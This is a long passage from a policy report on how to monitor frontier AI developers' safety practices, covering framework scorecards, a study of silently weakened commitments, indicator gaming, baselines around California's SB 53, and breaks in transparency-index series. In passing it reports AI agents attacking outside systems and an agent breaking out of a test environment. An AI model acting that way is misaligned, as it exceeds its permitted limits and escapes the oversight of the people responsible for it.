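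Each criterion receives a score from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. A company scores lower for saying that it "may consider" a measure than for promising to take it. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and the researchers call it aspirational. It is more informative to compare companies with what others have already written. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes audits and board oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

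Stelling and colleagues say that a company's written commitments may not match its practice. Their scores will be too low for companies with strong internal safeguards but little detail in their documents, and too high for companies that write good documents but do not follow them. The paper cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also check only whether a process is present, not how good it is, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

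SaferAI's ratings of companies' safety frameworks put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The two scorecards need not contradict each other, since Meta's framework made more explicit promises on some points. But a monitor who used the SaferAI score to measure safety practice would rank the two companies in the opposite order to AI Lab Watch. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) went further and called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

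Scoring also involved judgement. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them until few disagreements remained. That makes the scores more consistent, but it does not measure how often researchers working separately would have given the same ones. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. However, the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so anyone can dispute any score.

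SaferAI's assessment describes one moment, and within three months Anthropic had replaced the version of its safety policy that SaferAI scored. The researchers intend to keep their method fixed so that they can compare later versions, but a company's total score could stay the same while it strengthened some promises and dropped others. To detect such changes, a monitor has to track individual promises from one version to the next.

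### The "Silent Revision" study

In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured changes by comparing successive versions of developers' frameworks. The study covers every public version of 12 developers' frameworks, in 43 files, and nine companion documents, such as changelogs and announcements, in which companies described their revisions. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced promises across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. This produced 710 coded commitments.

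A monitor should save each document on the day it appears, because companies sometimes replace or remove earlier versions. Among the documents collected, there were nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of these replacements fixed typing errors or links, but in one, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Anthropic had removed three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

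For each commitment in the earlier version, the coder looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment is one that now appears only in another document or as a non-binding recommendation. The coder then added any new commitments. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how strongly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what happens as a result.

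The last step was to ask what someone who read only the company's account would learn. Three cases illustrate the possible answers:

- Meta's changelog stated that the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The company announced this change.
- Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not in which direction, so the change was partially announced.
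- OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned it. This change was silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

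strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Companies had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs; the other four were all xAI's. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is therefore 64 per cent (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30 per cent (118/392). When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the rates fell to 49 and 20 per cent.

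Across all 12 pairs, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, nearly half of them from Meta's and Anthropic's 2026 revisions. When all 173 are included, the share falls to just under half, so the 75 per cent figure does not show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

Companies were also less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies omitted the two kinds of change about equally often, but they more often mentioned weakenings vaguely, without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since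 the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

Longer explanations did not clearly help. Where companies listed their changes, 61 per cent of the changes were silent on the strict measure, compared with 70 per cent where they described them in prose. With only eight pairs, that gap could easily be chance. A redline, which marks every difference between two texts, did better. Anthropic published one for most of its revisions, and the one that Zhu checked in full showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose identified only three. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026, and 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure.

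The coding method gives reason for caution about these figures. Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu, who wrote the codebook and held the hypothesis being tested, settled the disputed cases alone. No second person coded anything independently. The models all belonged to Anthropic's Claude family, so they may share blind spots, and the documents they coded included Anthropic's own.

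On a sample of 50 commitments, two Claude models that had not taken part in the first round agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and which way it went, with alphas of at least 0.92. On whether a company had announced a change, the alphas were only 0.59 and 0.60, below Krippendorff's minimum. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced".

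Of the two headline rates, the strict one is the better choice for a series over several years because it changed less when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. It fell from 67 to 64 per cent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent because many changes were reclassified from "silent" to "partially announced". A small movement in the strict rate could still come from a new coder rather than from the companies. In the sample of 50, the two other models' strict rates were three and six percentage points below Zhu's.

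Zhu has no comparable figure for other regulated documents, so nobody can yet say whether 64 per cent is unusually high. The study also compares revisions before and after SB 53 took effect, but it has too few pairs to isolate the law's influence. The study is mainly useful to a monitor for its method. The EU's AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could calculate the rate for all of them without new powers. The Office would need at least two people to code a sample separately, because the lack of this check is the study's most serious weakness.

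### Writing to the indicator

Once companies know how a monitor scores them, they may improve the score without improving anything else. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly to protect their reputations. A company that wanted a better SaferAI score could add a paragraph on each missing topic in an afternoon.

The silent revision rate has its own loopholes. A company could publish a redline that marks a few important edits among hundreds of trivial ones, where readers could easily miss them, and its rate would still be zero by Zhu's definition. It could also move an awkward promise to another document, or write so vaguely from the start that it can change its practices without changing the text.

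SB 53 gives large developers a reason to promise less, because it fines them for failing to follow their own frameworks. A developer's lawyers might change "we will" to "we aim to" throughout its framework without any change in its safety practices. Its commitment scores would fall, and a monitor that tracked only these scores would wrongly conclude that its safety practices had got worse.

Practice indicators are harder to fake, but companies can still game them. If the target were 20 business days of outside access, a company could meet it by handing over an early version of the model on time while restricting how much the evaluator could test. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Evaluators are also poorly placed to complain, because companies grant access voluntarily and, as former METR researcher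 Lawrence Chan put it, "you have to stay on their good side".

Seth and Sankarapu argue that three pressures, not confined to any one company, favour easy measures that give shallower evidence. Developers want to release quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and tests of a model's visible behaviour are simpler to run than examinations of its internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu present these pressures as a reason to expect reliance on shallower evidence to persist, but do not claim to have proved the mechanism.

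A monitor can make gaming less rewarding by pairing indicators from different levels. It should report a framework's promise of outside testing alongside the number of days evaluators had, the version of the model they received and the limits on its use. Readers can then see if the promise has grown stronger while the testing has not. The monitor should also report the silent revision rate alongside the number of commitments, since a company with few promises has little to announce.

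Better rules can close some loopholes. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would prevent a company from hiding an important change among the edits in a redline. Coders should also search companion documents before recording a promise as removed.

The strongest protection is to check a few claims against internal records, which rarely happens at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of scientists, attributes the shortage of outside checks on frameworks partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised external audits. An auditor with access could pick, say, ten commitments at random each year and ask for evidence that the company had kept them. The company would know how the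 audit worked but not which commitments would be checked, so the surest way to do well would be to keep them all. It could still protect itself by making fewer commitments, which is another reason to track their number and strength alongside the audit results.

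## How is a baseline set when companies have already begun to change?

A monitoring programme's first annual report is a poor baseline, although it is the easiest to use. California's first report on incidents, due by 1 January 2027, will cover a period when SB 53 was already in force. If companies changed their behaviour as soon as the law began, the report would describe the new behaviour, and later reports might show little further change.

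First-year figures can also be unreliable. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, California's Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system when the duty to report began, and gave only contact details. A low count for early 2026 could mean that few incidents occurred, or that companies were unsure how to report them.

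### Changes before the start date

Companies had also been preparing for the law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months before it took effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). By October the law firm Skadden had listed steps developers could take in advance, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Anthropic's compliance framework is dated 19 December, and Zhu lists a new framework from xAI dated 30 December. A monitor who took a baseline on 31 December, the day before the law took effect, would have counted both documents as pre-law practice.

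Economists call such early changes anticipation, and they can be large. In March 2016, the British government announced a tax on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, which it began charging in April 2018. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, used supermarket websites to track the share of drinks above that threshold, and compared it with a continuation of the trend before the announcement. The share had hardly moved 50 days after the announcement, but 50 days before the tax began it was 19.5 percentage points below the old trend. That was more than half of the 33.8-point gap reached by February 2019.

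A later study, *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, used data that began only in November 2017, when manufacturers had already started changing their recipes. It found an immediate change of about 8 points when the tax began. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later study covered one supermarket and the 8 points leave out any change after the first. But someone who saw only the 8-point figure would think the tax had a much smaller effect.

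*Anticipatory changes in British household purchases of soft drinks* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2020) treats the announcement and the start of Britain's soft drinks tax as separate events, partly because manufacturers might not reverse their early changes if the government repealed the tax. Similarly, an AI company that wrote a framework to prepare for SB 53 might keep it even if Congress overrode the law.

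A tax gives companies a stronger financial reason to act early than a duty to publish does, so AI developers may have done less to prepare for SB 53 than companies do for a tax. They may also have prepared by promising less, to limit the risk of fines. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version that August. Nothing shows that xAI did this because of a coming law, but a monitor who set the baseline in December 2025 would miss the removal whatever the reason.

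### Which date to choose

SB 53 also followed more than two years of other pressure on companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the voluntary promises in this timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies join in September 2023, and Apple joins in July 2024. |
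| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047, which Newsom vetoes that September. |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. |
| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53. |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect. |

No date on this list marks the start of pressure on companies. Even the vetoed bill may have added pressure, since Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53 as a pared-back successor to that bill. Companies could have expected some kind of California law from early 2024.

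Moving the baseline date by a few weeks can greatly change the trend a monitor reports. Of the 12 developers whose frameworks Zhu collected, five had published one by the end of January 2025, and the other seven published their first between 3 and 17 February. A monitor who counted frameworks in January would later report a large increase that a monitor who first counted in March would miss. All 12 had a framework months before Newsom signed SB 53.

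### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose a monitor scores developers from 0 to 100 on one indicator, using the same rules each time. The figures here are invented.

| Date of measurement | Situation | Score | Gain by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Before the White House commitments | 30 | 30 |
| June 2025 | Before the EU Code and the signing of SB 53 | 40 | 20 |
| December 2025 | Just before SB 53 takes effect | 55 | 5 |
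| December 2026 | End of the law's first year | 60 | – |

The final score is 60 in every comparison, but the apparent gain shrinks from 30 points to 20 and then to 5 as the baseline moves later. A programme that began with its first annual report would use the December 2026 score as its baseline and would find no gain.

The 30-point gain measures how far developers have come since before they made any of these promises to a government. The 20-point gain covers the period in which they could prepare for the EU Code and SB 53, as well as the law's first year. The 5-point gain covers only the change after SB 53 took effect. None of the three measures the effect of SB 53. Developers gained 15 points in the second half of 2025, when the Commission published the Code and Newsom signed SB 53, and the scores can't be used to determine how much either contributed.

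A monitor should therefore report all three gains every year, because a company could accurately cite the 30-point gain and a critic the 5-point gain. The monitor should also choose and explain the dates before scoring anything, so that nobody can suspect it of picking the most convenient result. If it needs a single headline figure for the period around SB 53, June 2025 is the best of these dates, because most developers already had frameworks to score and the final rush to prepare had not begun.

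Guidelines from the US environmental regulator, the EPA (2017), offer a precedent. They allow more than one baseline in a few cases, such as when nobody knows how well companies comply with existing rules, or when other rules under consideration would affect the analysis. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. The EPA also warns against adding baselines lightly, and this applies to the example too, even though the EPA's baselines are projections of a world without the new rule and those in the example are past measurements. Three dates are manageable, but with ten, readers could find support for almost any conclusion.

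### The study of White House commitments

Few people were measuring developers' behaviour on the dates that now matter. The closest thing to a broad measurement from before the mandates is a study by Wang and colleagues. They checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House, using 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. They scored each company on the evidence it had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

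The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices probably matched the commitments better to begin with.

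Single indicators make better baselines for SB 53 than the overall average, which also covers topics such as watermarking and support for climate research. For example, the researchers found evidence of red-teaming by outside testers, who try to make a model misbehave, at eight of the 16 companies. Only five had published safety evaluations that met the standard. A monitor could apply the same two tests to later documents.

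The study is limited as a baseline because it has no measurement from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the companies changed after they signed. The researchers' automated search also looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could have earned a point for something it did before it made the commitment. A score of zero means only that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures.

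Some high scores are also uninformative. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models to watermark.

The two researchers agreed on 76 per cent of their initial scores, but they would have agreed on about half by chance because yes and no answers were almost equally common. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.5, below the minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions. Discussion may have improved the final scores, but another team might not have reached the same ones.

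A single company's score can also noticeably change an average of 16 scores. The study gives the average for securing model weights as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table. A monitor should resolve such conflicts before using the figures as a baseline.

Stelling and colleagues also intended their 2025 scores as a baseline for tracking progress. The two studies measured different things, so the much lower median in 2025 does not mean that companies got worse after 2024. To compare the two dates, a monitor would have to score the original documents from both in the same way.

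### Rebuilding a baseline from archives

For disclosure and commitment indicators, a monitor can use published documents to set a baseline after companies have begun to change. The monitor begins by listing every version of these documents that each company released. Zhu searched the companies' own pages and announcements, then the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves dated copies of web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers only as leads and never inferred a missing version from a gap in the numbering.

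The monitor then saves each file with its source, its date and a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, so anyone can check that two people have the same file. The hash cannot prove when the company published the file. An archived copy shows that the file was online on a certain day, but the company may have published it earlier. The monitor can also check files against quotations in other people's work. Zhu compared the collected files with nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted, and all nine matched.

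Finally, coders score the old and new texts together without knowing which is which. Someone who expects companies to have improved may read a vague sentence more generously in a 2026 document than in a 2023 one, so the monitor removes names, dates and version numbers and shuffles the documents. The blind check in Zhu's study hid only the earlier codes, not the age of the texts. Hiding age completely is difficult, since a reference to SB 53 reveals the period. The monitor can ask coders to guess each document's date, then report how often they were right.

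Missing versions of company documents are a serious obstacle to setting a baseline. Zhu could not retrieve the original December 2025 version of Anthropic's compliance framework, which would show what the company was promising when SB 53 took effect. A state agency could ask Anthropic for a copy.

A version number may also refer to more than one text. In early 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework without changing the number. The new text changed the framework's scope and the condition for withholding a model, which went from a risk of a "catastrophic outcome" to a risk of a "threat scenario". Two researchers could both use "version 1.1" as their baseline and score different promises, so a monitor should identify each text by its hash.

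Sometimes only part of the old text is still available. The 2024 framework from Naver, a South Korean technology company, is public in English only as a summary page. Comparing that summary with the full 2026 document makes Naver appear to have added more promises than it did.

### What archives cannot supply

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the duties to send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk to California began on 1 January 2026. The state therefore has no earlier series, and archives cannot replace confidential information that nobody had to report. Three substitutes are possible, but all are biased.

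An agency could ask companies to search their 2025 records for events that would now count as critical safety incidents. Companies know the most about what happened, but they did not keep their records with that definition in mind, and those with the most thorough logs would tend to find the most incidents. Companies might also overcount incidents in 2025 to make 2026 look like an improvement, or undercount them to avoid awkward questions about the past.

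Interviews with current and former employees could recover practices that nobody wrote down, such as how often managers cut testing short. But people forget routine events, and those who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. Wang and colleagues report that *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original White House signatories what they had done in the first year. Six answered, and the seventh, Inflection, later received the lowest score of the group in the researchers' own study. Excluding Inflection would have raised the group's average from 69 to 74 per cent.

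Public incident databases don't rely on companies' answers, but they include only what someone has made public, so they will miss most events that stay inside a company. They may also grow simply because journalists pay more attention. CalMatters reported growing public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems in 2026. A similar event in 2025 might have received less coverage, which would make that year look safer than it was. A monitor should publish estimates from these substitutes separately, with a range for each, and not add them to the start of the official series.

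States can still avoid the same gap for the next set of laws. Companies can already prepare for the New York and Illinois duties that begin in January 2027, and for the changes that California proposed in November. An agency that wants a baseline should save every framework in December 2026 and ask each large developer the same few questions about testing and incidents. The answers will reflect changes that companies made because of SB 53, but those changes belong in a baseline for measuring what happens after the newer laws begin.

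## How can figures be compared when definitions and companies change?

A baseline is useful only if later figures measure the same thing. A break in series is a point where a change of definition, method or coverage prevents direct comparison of earlier and later figures. A programme that lasts several years will almost certainly have some breaks, and they have four main causes.

If California widens its definition of a critical safety incident, its count will probably rise even if companies have no more accidents than before. Earlier and later figures could also stop being comparable if a body such as the OECD issues a new version of its questionnaire, or if California updates SB 53's definitions after their yearly review. A new reporting threshold can have the same effect on pollution data.

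A monitor may keep the same definition but change its method, for example by searching companies' websites one year and asking the companies for evidence the next.

Coverage changes when the monitor changes its rule for which companies to include or the unit it counts, for example by counting subsidiaries instead of parent companies.

Finally, companies enter and leave the monitored group even when the rules stay the same. If a company grows large enough to be covered by a law and publishes less than the others, average disclosure falls even though no company has changed what it publishes.

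### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

All four causes affect the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. They give each developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model, from the training data to the tests for risks. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. Companies seem to have disclosed more in 2024 and then less in 2025.

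For the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched the internet for public information about ten developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did so. The reports included information the developers had never published before, which the researchers then made public. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 14 developers would have averaged about 44, so roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise from 2023 came from asking developers for information. The public gained that information, but the rise does not show what developers would have disclosed unprompted.

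For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some rules became stricter. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to satisfy. A company that lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud provider used, can now earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

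The set of companies changed too. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to submit reports, so the researchers compiled reports on six others themselves, with help from an AI agent. They had never scored four of these 13 companies before.

These changes are easy to miss. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the university's announcement, mentions the new criteria. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports a drop from 58 to 40 without mentioning them. *MÖVE* (2026), a paper on testing language models for the German public sector, suggests that companies may be releasing models faster than they can document them. The researchers also rewrote the questions about mitigating risks, so the rise in that average score from 31 to 37 per cent between the same two editions does not by itself show that companies became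 more open about safety.

### How much of the fall is real?

The published scores for each company allow a fairer comparison. In this table, the averages for the smaller groups are calculated from those scores.

| Companies compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| Nine companies in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
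| Seven of those nine, which submitted reports both times | – | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Six companies in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | −10.8 |

(Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and for Meta, 31 and 28. The table uses the higher ones, because only they produce the published average.)

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by 6.1 points. The other 11.1 points of the overall 17.2-point fall came from companies entering and leaving. The five that left had averaged 62.6 in 2024, and they included that year's top scorer, the group behind the StarCoder coding model. The four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5 in 2025.

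How the data was collected may explain some of the remaining 6.1 points. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and the fall is only 1.9 points if both are excluded. If the researchers had kept their 2024 practice of scoring only companies that submitted reports, they would have reported a fall from 58 to 54.

The rest of the fall could still reflect real changes. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points partly because anyone could download its main model in 2024 but not its main model in 2025. Companies that decline to submit reports may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on material that companies must publish anyway, such as their terms of use. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

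The 6.1-point figure also depends heavily on IBM, whose score rose by 31 points. The other eight companies' scores fell by 10.8 points on average.

None of these comparisons removes the effect of the new indicators. The researchers published no 2025 scores under the old indicators, so nobody can say how much of the 6.1-point fall is due to the new ones. Because some rules became stricter and others looser, the fall might have been larger under the old indicators.

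The most trustworthy evidence is therefore about specific information, where a drop in disclosure is clear whichever rubric a researcher uses. In 2024 AI21 Labs said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent for its newer model. OpenAI had described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, but said little about this for its later model o3. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

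Large differences between companies are also fairly reliable, because the new questions applied to all of them. IBM and Meta, which submitted reports both times, were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. Some of IBM's gain may reflect better form-filling, since its answers closely followed the researchers' examples. Even so, the evidence supports the conclusion that Meta and OpenAI became less open about their main models, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

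No 2026 edition appears to have been published by early December. In October, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, still presented the 2025 results as the latest, though it warned readers that the criteria had changed. The next edition would be the first to cover a period when SB 53 was in force. If the researchers keep the 2025 indicators, they will be able, for the first time since 2024, to compare two editions that use the same questions.

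### California's count of high-risk systems

A count can also jump when the definition stays the same and little has changed in the world. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list the "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies every year. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, for example on employment, housing or criminal justice.

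The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes the first list, for which the department asked 204 agencies about high-risk systems. None of the 198 that replied reported one. The next list, in the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), used the same definition and contained six systems in use, one in development and one that an agency had abandoned.

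According to LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the prisons department had used one of the six systems, an assessment tool called COMPAS, for at least a decade, so the higher count did not mean that the state had just started using all six. The technology department attributed the increase to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, which included meeting agencies and questioning them about their systems.

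That explanation is probably incomplete. The department interviewed the agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so the interviews were better suited to removing mistaken entries than to finding missing ones. Six agencies withdrew a total of seven systems. The interviews do not explain why agencies that had reported nothing the first time later reported systems. Clearer instructions may have helped, as may press coverage of the first result. LAist notes that this result had contradicted public evidence.

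The new count may still be too low. CalMatters' *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), a commentary by the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, lists known systems that are still missing, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. When they requested the data behind the first list, they received a spreadsheet with one column of answers, and every agency's answer was "no".

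Even the number of agencies is not comparable between the two surveys. It fell from 204 to 182, but the first survey counted California State University as 24 separate bodies and the second counted it as one, which is enough to explain the whole fall. How the university is counted also affects the results. Four agencies, including the university, reported systems in the second survey. If the department had again counted the university's parts separately, the number could have been from four to 27, depending on how many of those parts used the systems.

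Asking agencies when they started using each system would have made the two lists much easier to compare. The department could then have separated new systems from old ones that it had only just learned about, and corrected the zero in the first list. California's Office of Emergency Services can make the same distinction for critical safety incidents, because companies must give the date of each one. It could publish one count by the date of the incident and another by the date of the report, and revise the first as late reports arrive. It should also publish the exact form that companies filled in each year, so that readers can see when the questions changed.

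### Bridging a break

The easiest remedy is a constant panel, the set of companies that the monitor measures in every period under comparison. The monitor calculates the panel's average for each year and publishes it beside the average for all companies. Readers need both because the full average describes the industry as it is now, including newcomers that may be the least open, while the panel average shows whether the same companies have changed. Only the agency can calculate the panel average for confidential data such as incident reports.

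Over five years, a constant panel may shrink to a few companies. The monitor can instead compare each pair of consecutive years using every company present in both, then add up the changes. This method, called chaining, uses more of the data but can give a different result from the constant panel. In the transparency index, the eight companies in both the 2023 and 2024 editions gained 19 points on average, and the nine in both 2024 and 2025 lost about six, so the chained gain is about 13 points. The six companies in all three editions gained seven points on average. Before it sees the results, the monitor should choose one method as its main measure and decide how to treat companies that merge.

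A constant panel of companies does not help when the questions change. To keep figures comparable in that case, the monitor needs a frozen core, a small set of indicators that it promises not to alter. The wording of each indicator, the evidence coders may use, the date they collect it and the rule for awarding a point must all stay the same.

The nine indicators that stayed unchanged in the transparency index could serve as a core, and Wan and colleagues used them to compare what companies disclosed in different years. But nobody chose them for that purpose, and there are so few that, if each is worth one point, a single changed answer moves a company's core score by 11 percentage points. A monitor should choose its core at the start and include several indicators for each kind of behaviour it wants to follow.

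When the monitor does have to replace its rubric, it should score one year under both the old version and the new one. This is called overlap scoring. Suppose that the same coders score the same companies, with these invented results:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 58 | – |
| Year two | 50 | 40 |

A reader who saw only the 58 and the 40 would think that companies had become 18 points less open. The extra score of 50 divides the fall into two parts:

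40 − 58 = (50 − 58) + (40 − 50)

−18 = −8 + −10

Companies' scores fell by eight points on unchanged questions, which is a real change. The other ten points come from the change of rubric, because they are the difference between the two rubrics' scores for the same behaviour in the same year. Without the score of 50, the monitor could not have separated the real change from the effect of the new rubric.

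The ten-point difference is an average, and it may not apply to any single company. If there were only two companies, one might score 70 on the old rubric and 65 on the new, while the other might score 30 and 15. The averages would still be 50 and 40, but one company's score would be five points lower on the new rubric and the other's 15 points lower. The monitor should therefore publish every company's scores on both rubrics.

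The monitor should also be careful about extending the old series. Suppose the average on the new rubric rises from 40 to 44 in year three. The average on the old rubric would have been 54 if the gap between the rubrics is always ten points, or 55 if the new score is always 80 per cent of the old one. The monitor can't tell which is right without scoring with the old rubric again. It is safer to report a rise of four points on the new rubric and mark the break on any chart.

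The monitor can also apply the new rubric to the documents from year one. If that gave an average of 45, companies' average score would have fallen by five points on the new rubric, compared with eight on the old. Both figures could be correct, because the two rubrics measure different things, so the monitor should report both.

Overlap scoring has to be planned before the monitor collects its data, because the monitor must ask both the old and the new questions in the year of the change. The companies that submitted reports to the transparency index in 2025 answered the 2025 questions. A researcher who now scored those reports on the 2024 indicators would find many answers missing, and could not tell whether a company had refused to disclose something or had not been asked. Asking both sets would have meant up to 191 questions instead of 100. A monitor with a smaller budget could ask a random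 sample of the old questions alongside the new ones, but its estimate of the real change would be less precise.

### Keeping the indicators up to date

A rubric that never changes has the opposite fault. It may measure last year's technology so consistently that the monitor misses what matters now.

Wan and colleagues had good reasons to rewrite their indicators. The 2023 version had no indicators on agents or on the synthetic data that companies increasingly use for training. Companies could also earn points for statements too vague to be useful, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". Similarly, a safety monitor that had kept its 2023 questions might have asked how companies tested chatbots for harmful answers. Companies could have improved on that measure every year while the monitor recorded nothing about agents that break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's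 did in July 2026.

Old indicators can also stop distinguishing between companies. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes to their models. As long as every company publishes both, those indicators will add the same two points to every score and be useful only for detecting a company that stops.

Revision is normal in long-running indices. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which assesses how AI is governed around the world, changed its indicators and scoring for its second edition. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the Human Development Index, a well-known measure of countries' progress, changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still among the most trusted of its kind. They acknowledge that such changes make editions harder to compare.

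A monitor can cover new technology and still compare results across years by adding a rotating supplement to the frozen core. If it uses 20 indicators, for example, 15 could form the core and stay the same for five years. The other five could change every year, with their results reported separately and kept out of the core score. In 2027 the supplement might cover how long a company's internal agents work without human steering and how much computing power the company devotes to automating AI development.

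If a supplementary question proves useful, the monitor can keep it for a second year and then move it into the core. It can then use the two years of results to calculate the core score for both years with and without the new indicator. When the monitor retires an old indicator, it should likewise publish the score with and without it for at least one year. The old and new versions of the score then overlap for at least a year at each revision, and the monitor never has to replace most of the rubric at once.

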